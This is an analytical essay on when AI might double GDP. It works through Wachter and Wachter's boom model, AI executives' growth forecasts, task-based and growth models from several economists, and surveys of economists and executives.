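Cumulative growth from AI is s × (M − 1), where s is AI's starting share of GDP and M is the factor by which AI output has grown. GDP has doubled when this equals 1, so

M = 1 + 1/s = 1 + 1/0.03085 = 33.4

Each boom multiplies AI output by 2.69, and the spare equipment that firms hold in case of later booms adds another 1.9 percent. If n is the number of booms, counting the first,

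n = ln(33.4 / 1.019) / 0.99 = 3.5

Booms come in whole numbers, so doubling GDP takes four. GDP is 58 percent above its starting level after three booms and 162 percent above it after four.

GDP would take four booms to double at any starting share between 1.9 and 5.3 percent. The boom size matters more than the starting share. Tracking the firms' capital year by year gives a boom size of 3.49, at which three booms would be enough and GDP would double in the singularity scenario. If firms were already building for a likely second boom, the boom size would be 1.89 and doubling would take six booms.

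In the model, the chance of a boom is 4 percent each year after 2030. The chance of no boom in T years is 0.96^T, which falls to one half after 17 years. The waits for two and three booms come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any number of booms in a given number of years.

| Scenario | Further booms needed after 2030 | Median wait | Median date | Chance of doubling by 2050 |
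|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 1 | 17 years | 2047 | 56 percent |
| Transformative | 2 | 42 years | 2072 | 19 percent |
| Moderate | 3 | 67 years | 2097 | 4 percent |

The chance that AI alone doubles GDP by 2050 is about 25 percent when the last column is weighted by the odds of the scenarios (25, 50 and 25 percent). More than half of that chance comes from the singularity scenario. The chance falls to 11 percent if the long-run boom probability is 2 percent, which fits share prices better after accounting for ordinary growth and buybacks. It falls to 6 percent if the yearly chance of a boom in the window is also 30 percent instead of 50.

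A fourth boom would immediately multiply AI output by 1.93, from $14,771 billion to about $28,500 billion. That would be more than enough to double GDP before firms install any new equipment, so construction would not delay the doubling by much.

Wachter and Wachter get much earlier dates for such milestones by assuming that AI output grows steadily at its expected rate of 6.8 percent. They calculate that AI output would pass $30 trillion around 2040 in the singularity scenario, 2055 in the transformative and 2071 in the moderate. They compare this with the potential market for AI given in SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, $26.5 trillion. By the same method, AI alone would double GDP in 2038, 2053 and 2068, 9 to 29 years before the median dates in the table. A few paths with many booms raise the expected rate, so the wait on a typical path would be much longer.

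### Adding ordinary growth

Even without AI, ordinary growth of 2.5 percent a year would double GDP in 28 years, or by about 2051 if we count from 2023, just before the first boom. How much sooner GDP doubles with AI depends partly on what the AI sector does between booms.

Wachter and Wachter write in their conclusion that the rest of the economy keeps growing at its historical rate. If AI output changes only when a boom arrives, GDP after t years, relative to 2023, is

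(1 − s) × 1.025^t + s × M

If ordinary growth raises output in both sectors, it is

(1 + s × (M − 1)) × 1.025^t

The table gives the year in which each formula reaches 2 if no boom arrives after 2030.

| Scenario | Only the rest of the economy has ordinary growth | Both sectors have it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2051 | 2049 |
| Transformative | 2048 | 2044 |
| Singularity | 2038 | 2033 |

The second column is probably more realistic over several decades. AI firms also benefit from a growing workforce and everyday improvements, and it would be strange for the most innovative part of the economy to go 20 years without growing. But the model may already count some of those improvements as a boom, in which case the second column includes them twice.

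The moderate scenario barely changes the doubling date because its one boom adds 5.4 percent to GDP only once. Ordinary growth adds that much in about two years, so GDP doubles two years sooner. If the rest of the economy has ordinary growth but AI does not, GDP doubles just six months sooner. In that case, the boom raises AI output to $2,039 billion by 2051, compared with $1,488 billion under ordinary growth without a boom. The difference is 2.3 percent of 2023 GDP, about half of what the economy adds each year by then, which is almost 5 percent of 2023 GDP.

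The 58 percent gain in the singularity scenario equals almost 19 years of ordinary growth. The 2033 and 2038 dates assume that firms have installed all the equipment they want. If firms close only a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want each year, the first date moves to 2034 and the second stays the same.

Booms can also arrive after 2030, and fewer are needed to double GDP as ordinary growth accumulates. In the transformative scenario, for example, one more boom is enough from 2033 onward if both sectors have ordinary growth. With the scenarios weighted by their odds and a 4 percent chance of a boom in each year after 2030, GDP has an even chance of doubling by 2044 if both sectors have ordinary growth and by 2045 if only the rest of the economy does. That is six or seven years earlier than without AI. With a 10 percent chance of a boom in each year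 of the window and 2 percent in each year afterwards, the median doubling dates are 2049 and 2051, respectively, so AI makes little difference to the typical outcome.

### Forecasts from the AI industry

People who run AI companies expect a doubling much sooner. In May 2026 Elon Musk told *Forbes* that "the economy is probably twice its current size in 5, maybe 6 years" (quoted in Wachter and Wachter). That would take growth of 12 to 15 percent a year.

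Wachter and Wachter compare Musk's forecast with the 58 percent growth in their singularity scenario, but his forecast starts from 2026 and includes ordinary growth, while their figure starts from 2023 and excludes it. Measured from 2026 with ordinary growth included, the singularity scenario makes the economy about 79 percent larger by 2031 and 83 percent larger by 2032. This assumes that today's GDP includes almost none of the gain from the first boom, which is consistent with the productivity data so far. The scenario still falls short of a doubling, which would take about 3.3 booms, counting the first. In practice, that means three more booms within six years, but that period allows only two.

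Musk's forecasts for the next year or so have become more modest. At the end of 2025 he expected double-digit US growth within 18 months (Stocktwits, *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months*). In September 2026 he guessed that AI would raise US growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027, "maybe even more" (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%*, 2026). If growth is 4 percent in 2027, GDP would then have to grow by 14 to 18 percent a year to double on his schedule.

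Musk has also forecast that within five years companies will be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing into space every year. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this would eventually sustain a stock of about 1,000 gigawatts, since a quarter wears out each year. At their price of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the equipment would be worth about as much as the AI capital in the singularity scenario. But they note that Van Nieuwerburgh calculates costs as high as $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the same 1,000 gigawatts would correspond to 4.2 booms, enough to double GDP.

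Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth a year implies a similar pace. In February he told Dwarkesh Patel 10 to 20 percent, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei said that the industry's computing power was growing about threefold a year but that the economy could not grow nearly that fast. If computing became most of what the economy produced, computing's growth would have to slow to the economy's pace. He also worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places connected to it while hardly rising elsewhere.

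Growth of 10 percent a year for a decade would take 3.6 booms, counting the first, and growth of 15 percent would take 4.3. Wachter and Wachter equate Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with about three booms after the first, or about four in total. They estimate that it would add $52 trillion a year to output, enough to expand a US economy of about $31.5 trillion to 2.7 times its size. The economy would need seven to ten years to grow that much at 10 to 15 percent a year, so the two forecasts are compatible only if the geniuses' output arrives gradually. This is roughly what Amodei told Patel. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he also expects companies to need time to change how they work.

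Wachter and Wachter say that Amodei has moved his forecast for this "country" to roughly 2028. In the interview, he gives 2028 as the date on the slowest path he finds plausible, and the AI industry's revenue still reaches trillions of dollars by 2030 on that path. Revenue of $5 trillion would be close to AI output in the transformative scenario and about a fifth of the AI output needed to double GDP on its own.

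Another Anthropic forecast falls within the model's range. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in October, its co-founder Jack Clark cited internal models in which US GDP rises from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is an increase of 47 percent, though The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) described it as nearly a doubling. Clark called the projection "very outlandish". If the figures are adjusted for inflation, they imply growth of 8 to 10 percent a year and about 2.5 booms, which falls between the transformative and singularity scenarios.

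In a widely shared post that Musk endorsed, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to consider "pricing in economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, which would make the economy 1,024 times as large after ten years. But Douglas did not specify how often GDP would double, and two doublings in the decade would be enough to fit the plural. That would require growth of 15 percent a year, about the same as the top of Amodei's narrower range.

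| Forecast | Growth per year | Booms needed, counting the first |
|---|---|---|
| Clark: $44 trillion by 2030 | 8 to 10 percent | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| Musk: twice the size in five or six years | 12 to 15 percent | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| Amodei: ten years of rapid growth | 10 to 15 percent | 3.6 to 4.3 |
| Amodei: the "country of geniuses" at full output | not stated | about 4.1 |
| Douglas: two doublings in the 2030s | 15 percent | 4.3 to 4.9 |
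| Douglas: a doubling every year of the 2030s | 100 percent | 10.3 to 10.7 |

Every row except "country of geniuses" assumes ordinary growth of 2.5 percent in both sectors and enough time for firms to install their equipment. The Douglas rows give a range because a larger AI sector in 2030 makes each later boom more valuable but also raises GDP at the start of the decade.

Even with the published odds, these forecasts are far from the model's likely outcomes for the 2030s. With a 4 percent chance of a boom each year, the expected number of booms in the ten years after 2030 is 0.4. The chance that GDP doubles once in that time is about 11 percent, and the chance that it doubles twice is about 2 percent. To agree with Douglas, someone would have to believe that booms will remain frequent well after the window closes.

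The model's growth forecasts are still much more optimistic than those of many economists. Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would lose in the singularity scenario, where GDP would grow by about 24 percent in 2030 even if firms closed only a third of their capital gap each year. They would also lose if the transformative scenario were followed by another boom between 2031 and 2033. Together, these outcomes have a probability of about 30 percent in the model.

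### How fast have economies doubled before?

Wachter and Wachter compare their scenarios with earlier periods of rapid growth, using GDP per person. The doubling times in the table are new calculations from their figures.

| Episode | Period | GDP per person multiplied by | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution | 1760–1840 | 1.7 | 105 years |
| US railway era | 1850–1910 | 2.8 | 40 years |
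| US Second Industrial Revolution | 1870–1920 | 2.4 | 40 years |
| Japan | 1945–1970 | 10 | 7.5 years |
| South Korea | 1960–1990 | 13 | 8 years |
| Singapore | 1965–1990 | 8 | 8 years |
| China | 1990–2020 | 10 | 9 years |

Wachter and Wachter's table also lists AI scenarios, with multiples of 2.7, 7.2 and 19.5 over five years. As they point out, these multiples measure productivity in one sector that starts at 3 percent of GDP. The 19.5 is therefore not directly comparable with South Korea's multiple of 13 over 30 years, and their remark that the window could deliver in five years what took East Asia 30 is true only of that sector.

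Including ordinary growth, the whole economy grows from 2023 to 2030 by a factor of 1.25 in the moderate scenario, 1.42 in the transformative scenario and 1.88 in the singularity scenario. Growth in the singularity scenario averages 9.4 percent a year, about as fast as in post-war Japan. Japan kept up that pace for 25 years, but the singularity scenario lasts for seven and then depends on booms that come once every 25 years on average.

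A sector can grow much faster than the economy around it, as American railways did. Track length grew 18-fold between 1850 and 1890, from about 9,000 miles to 164,000, doubling roughly every ten years. US GDP per person took about 40 years to double in that era. In the singularity scenario, AI capital grows by a similar factor, from $620 billion to $12,769 billion, but in less than a decade. Railways also kept expanding until 1916, well after the first construction boom, which fits a series of booms better than a single one.

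The East Asian cases show that a large economy can double in under ten years, but they are weak evidence that the United States could. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu notes that double-digit growth has happened many times as "catch-up growth". Japan and South Korea could import machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, whereas a country at the technological frontier has to wait for someone to invent new ones. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy finds that GDP per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

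Over a longer period, growth has sped up. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists the time each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong collected. The first took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. Later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years, and the fastest took 15, ending in 1975. Since then, doublings have taken 20 years or more. These figures are for total output, so part of the acceleration came from population growth. Musk's five or six years would still be less than half the shortest doubling time on the list.

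Davidson attributes the long acceleration to a feedback loop in which higher output supported more people, who then produced more output and more ideas. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children. AI that could do people's work might restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers. Wachter and Wachter's model has no such feedback, since the long-run boom probability stays at 4 percent however large the AI sector becomes.

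## Do other models of AI and growth give a similar timetable?

Most economists who model AI start from the work it can do, not from what technology firms spend. Their estimates of the GDP gain by 2030 range from under 1 percent to 32 percent, compared with 5, 20 and 58 percent in Wachter and Wachter's three scenarios. In models where AI helps to build more AI, the economy grows faster, doubling every three or four years.

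### Adding up tasks

Daron Acemoglu divides the economy into tasks and multiplies four numbers to get the gain in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used their own inputs in the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The inputs below come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

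| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Average cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |

The gap comes from several inputs. Aghion and Bunel's first three figures are higher than Acemoglu's by factors of 3, 2.2 and 1.5, which multiply to about ten. Acemoglu thinks his own result may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and he puts the gain below 0.53 percent when harder tasks are included. Aghion and Bunel also make a historical comparison, in which AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe. That is about twice their task-based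 figure.

Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to allow for the extra equipment that more productive firms buy. GDP after ten years would then be 1 percent higher with Acemoglu's inputs and 10 percent higher with theirs. GDP would double a few months sooner with Acemoglu's gain and four years sooner with Aghion and Bunel's.

The low estimates are less independent than they look. According to Cunningham's list of the assumptions behind each forecast, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and an IMF study of Europe both use Acemoglu's 23 percent figure. The Penn Wharton model projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and the IMF study projects gains of about 1 percent over five years. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton took the figure from the same 2024 study. If that figure is too pessimistic, all three forecasts are too low.

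### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

Korinek and colleagues extend the task method to cover capital, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Their publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits from high expectations of it. Their starting value for the share of tasks that AI affects today comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's model. However, the lowest of their three scenarios is close to Acemoglu's estimate, they assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and anyone can change the inputs in an online tool. They also state that the paper's views are not necessarily Anthropic's.

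The model divides jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, and all others. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers, and AI affects tasks only in this group. AI can either help a worker do a task faster or do the task without one. The saving is the same either way, but in the second case the money that used to pay the worker goes to the owners of machines.

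In the substantial scenario, AI is able to help with 30 percent of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030. People use it 40 percent of the time on those tasks, so it takes part in 12 percent of all work. It makes that work 57 percent more productive, a gain of 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so the TFP gain is roughly

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent, much more than TFP, because machines take over three quarters of this work and firms need 14 percent more capital to run them. By simple growth accounting, the extra capital adds about 5.5 percent to output, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent.

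| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
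| Labour's share of income (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The GDP gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Nearly all of this difference comes from the share of work and the productivity gain, because the share of work multiplied by the logarithm of the productivity gain is also 20 times as large.

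At the extreme scenario's growth rate, incomes would double about every five years. But the model stops at 2030, partly because it leaves out advances in robotics, and it does not show that such growth would last. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so another year or two of normal growth would not rule out any of them.

The results depend on how easily firms can raise money. If unlimited capital were available at a fixed return, as Wachter and Wachter assume, GDP would rise by 10 percent in the substantial scenario and 43 percent in the extreme one. If capital were much scarcer than in the main version, the gains would be 6 and 21 percent.

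Firms' spending plans offer a check on the scenarios. Without AI, the model's capital stock is 3.5 times GDP, or about $110 trillion for today's US economy. The substantial scenario adds roughly $15 trillion to that, and the extreme scenario adds $62 trillion. A dollar of AI equipment has to earn 40 cents a year, compared with 11.5 cents for capital in the model, so a smaller stock of it can produce the same income. That stock would be about $4 trillion in the substantial scenario and $18 trillion in the extreme one. The five technology firms are on course to own $2.2 trillion of AI equipment by the end of 2027. They would have to double that in two years to reach the substantial scenario and multiply it by eight to reach the extreme one. This calculation overstates how much equipment they would need because it treats all the extra capital as AI equipment.

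### When expected automation pays for the computers

The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE in which the prospect of automation determines how much the world invests in computing. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output goes toward more chips. Human workers take two decades to raise and train, while the number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories can produce chips. Investment in the model follows the path that leaves households best off over their lifetimes. Since the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, reaching full automation a little sooner is worth an enormous investment.

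Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth can pass 20 percent a year, which doubles output in under four years, when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. They then add three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year, which doubles output in six years, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

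GATE's timetable already looks doubtful. In its standard version, growth is 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The five technology firms spent $381 billion that year, 1.5 percent of that amount. With two of the obstacles included, the recommended investment is still about 15 percent of world output.

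Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. Wachter and Wachter's method suggests instead that firms do not share GATE's expectations, because they would otherwise be spending many times more. GATE may be leaving out obstacles that investors can see. It has no robotics, no delay while firms learn to use AI, and no monopolies. It also leaves out growth in total factor productivity, but including that would push its forecasts even higher. Cunningham says that GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

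### When AI does the research

AI could also speed up the discovery of new technology, including better AI. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this feedback. A common version is

growth of technology ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ

where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. What matters is the ratio λ/β.

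The ratio is about one third for the economy as a whole, according to one well-known estimate. Each time technology doubles, keeping up the pace of progress then takes 2³, or eight, times as much research effort. If machines do the research, effort can grow in line with output. But output only roughly doubles when technology doubles, so effort does too, and progress slows down. Automating research alone would therefore not cause a lasting explosion in growth.

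The ratio seems to be very different in some fields. In computer chips it may be about 5, so doubling the technology would require only 15 percent more effort. In AI software it appears to be above 1, in which case doubling the technology would supply more than enough extra research to double it again, and each doubling would come faster than the last. METR's evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up is about this feedback loop in software.

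Even with a ratio of one third, a burst of progress is possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months, and at that rate it would grow eightfold in two and a half years.

The burst could end early if experiments have to be run one after another, or if AI needs data that only real economic activity can supply. Competition can also slow it, because a company has little reason to pay for an invention that a rival will overtake within months.

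Automating production has a more certain effect on growth. Suppose machines can do all work and only land remains scarce, earning 5 percent of income. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in about four years. With today's capital share of one third, the same progress gives growth of 1.5 percent a year.

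Trammell and Korinek do not say when any of this might happen. Cunningham reports that in the model from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises to about 18 percent a year if AI can do all work within 20 years.

The Anthropic Institute paper includes research but leaves out most of the feedback. Even in its extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimates of this effect are probably a lower bound.

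### Weak links

Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic Institute scenarios, is also a leading source of the argument against sudden growth. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he says that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. His example of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost everything else on board worked.

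A short calculation gives a sense of how tight this limit is. Suppose AI did all cognitive work for nothing, and everyone it displaced moved to the remaining tasks. With s for the share of costs that disappears and σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, GDP relative to its starting level would be

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Cognitive work is 62 percent of labour costs and labour is 60 percent of all costs, so cognitive work's share of all costs, s, is 0.37. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, GDP roughly doubles. At the 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute model, it rises by a factor of 2.6. If nobody changed jobs, GDP would rise by factors of only 1.2 and 1.6. Weak links do not rule out a doubling of GDP, but reaching it without more capital would require free AI for every kind of cognitive work and useful new jobs for most of the people who now do that work.

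The timing depends on how quickly machines take over tasks. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2 percent of the tasks people still do have become automated each year. At that pace, half of today's human tasks would remain after 34 years. They call this estimate "heroic" because they made it with ChatGPT's research tool and plan to improve on it. Measured the same way, AI would have to automate about 2 percent of remaining tasks a year to reach the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario and 8 percent to reach the extreme one, on top of the automation already part of ordinary growth.

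*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives the cautious results from Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. The weak-link model can produce double-digit growth within 14 years, so its cautious forecasts come as much from slow automation as from the weak links.

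### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive GDP growth. But they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. At their baseline of 4 to 5 percent, GDP would double in 14 to 18 years.

They suggest thinking about how rich people will be before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by the fifteenth requires 6.1 percent growth in each of the other ten.

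They argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions, including fast automation across the whole economy. AI use is still limited. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, and their own starting values imply that AI took part in only 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. The best reply is that AI does not have to reach the whole economy, since growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario with AI taking part in 30 percent of work. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because going from 1.4 to 30 percent by 2030 requires a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

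People also have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces as it gets cheaper, instead of on things it cannot supply. Scarce natural resources are a weak objection, because they account for less than 5 percent of income and Trammell and Korinek find no noticeable rise in that share. Human company is a stronger objection, because more computing power does not increase its supply and Korinek has suggested that people may still want other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services.

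Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Those owners can still keep up demand by spending their income on new data centres as well as consumer goods, both of which count towards GDP. Under standard assumptions in Trammell and Korinek's models, people do not cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration. Investment would fall short if investors lost confidence for a few years, as has happened with earlier technologies.

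For growth to be fast, cyberattacks that use AI must not destroy too much value. A single attack that cost 5 percent of GDP would set an economy growing 10 percent a year back by only six months. Repeated attacks could do more harm by making firms afraid to connect AI to their systems, which would slow automation.

The last condition, that AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively, does not seem necessary. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from research, GATE has no growth in total factor productivity, and automated production is enough for rapid growth in Trammell and Korinek's models.

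The number of conditions matters because their probabilities multiply. If each had an independent 60 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would be 8 percent, compared with 22 percent for just the first three. But the conditions are linked. AI that can automate most jobs quickly can probably automate much research too, so the conditions are more likely to hold together than if they were independent. Moll and Imas have a strong case against a decade of double-digit growth, but a weaker one against a single year of it, because a rapid catch-up in automation could produce such a year and then fade.

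Their bet against growth of 15 percent covers a single year, measured from the previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against such growth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). At those odds, a bet on such growth would break even if its chance were 20 percent. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the chance is about 30 percent.

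### What economists expect

The newest survey, Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) from 30 November 2026, reports that macroeconomists expect growth to continue, with little risk of a contraction soon. Their most common answer for when the next recession will begin was 2029 or later, and they considered a collapse in AI spending its most likely cause. They seem to take the investment surge seriously as a source of demand, but the survey does not cover a doubling of GDP or growth in the 2030s.

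Huxiu's *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026) describes an October *Financial Times* poll of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. In the poll, 54 percent expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years, but "significantly" could mean half a percentage point a year or five. Gad Levanon, quoted in the same EconoTimes roundup, expects US growth to average 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession. If that pace continued, US GDP would double in 18 to 23 years.

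About 80 percent of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

Executives are more hopeful about the next few years. Nick Bloom and colleagues questioned 6,000 of them through central bank surveys. According to a summary from Princeton (2026), the executives saw little effect of AI on productivity in the past three years but expect it to double productivity growth over the next three. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year, output would be about 4.5 percent larger after three years, close to the gain from Wachter and Wachter's first boom. The executives themselves use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so many are probably guessing.

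The American public expects a little more. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August about AI's abilities and use, and put their answers into the model. For the median respondent, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent higher than without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

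Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how economists and technologists stayed far apart after discussion, even when they had an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they differ less about AI than in the beliefs they start from. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs much stronger evidence to expect explosive growth than someone who starts from AI's recent progress.

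### The models side by side

The doubling times in the table are new calculations that assume ordinary growth of 2.5 percent a year. One column assumes that AI adds nothing after the period the model covers, and the other that the fastest growth in the model continues. For Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, the 2030 figures assume that the gain is spread evenly over the ten years from 2024.

| Model | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | Doubling time if the gain then stops | Doubling time if the fastest growth continues |
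|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.6 percent | 28 years | 27 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6 percent | 24 years | 20 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6 percent | 27 years | 24 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3 percent | 25 years | 12 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32 percent | 17 years | 4 years |
| Wachter and Wachter, moderate | 5 percent | 26 years | growth falls back |
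| Wachter and Wachter, transformative | 20 percent | 21 years | growth falls back |
| Wachter and Wachter, singularity | 58 percent | 9 years | growth falls back |
| Jones and Tonetti, cautious | not stated (4 percent by 2040) | 26 years | not stated |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest | not stated | not stated | 6 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | not stated | not stated | 14 to 18 years |
| GATE with obstacles | not stated | not stated | 6 years |
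| GATE, standard version | not stated | not stated | 3 years |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | not stated | not stated | 4 years |
| Trammell and Korinek, automated production | no date | no date | 4 years |

Much of the difference between the models' timetables comes from how much work AI does and how soon. In Acemoglu's model, AI profitably automates 4.6 percent of tasks after ten years, while in GATE it can do 30 percent or more within a few years. The strength of the weak links explains less of the difference than one would expect from the debate about them. The elasticity of substitution is 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model, 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute model and about 0.6 in GATE, and all three can produce growth above 10 percent.

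The GDP gain also depends on capital. AI does 30 percent of tasks in both Aghion and Bunel's estimate and the extreme scenario, but GDP rises by 10 percent in their estimate and 32 percent in the extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI saves more on each task and also draws in 56 percent more capital as machines replace people. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a given gain in GDP requires less equipment, because most of the benefit of a boom comes directly from higher productivity.

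The doubling time depends most on whether fast growth is assumed to last. In the extreme scenario, it is 17 years if AI's contribution ends in 2030 and four years if growth stays at its 2030 rate. To sustain that rate, AI would have to keep moving into new kinds of work after it had taken over most office tasks, and much of the remaining work is physical and needs robots.
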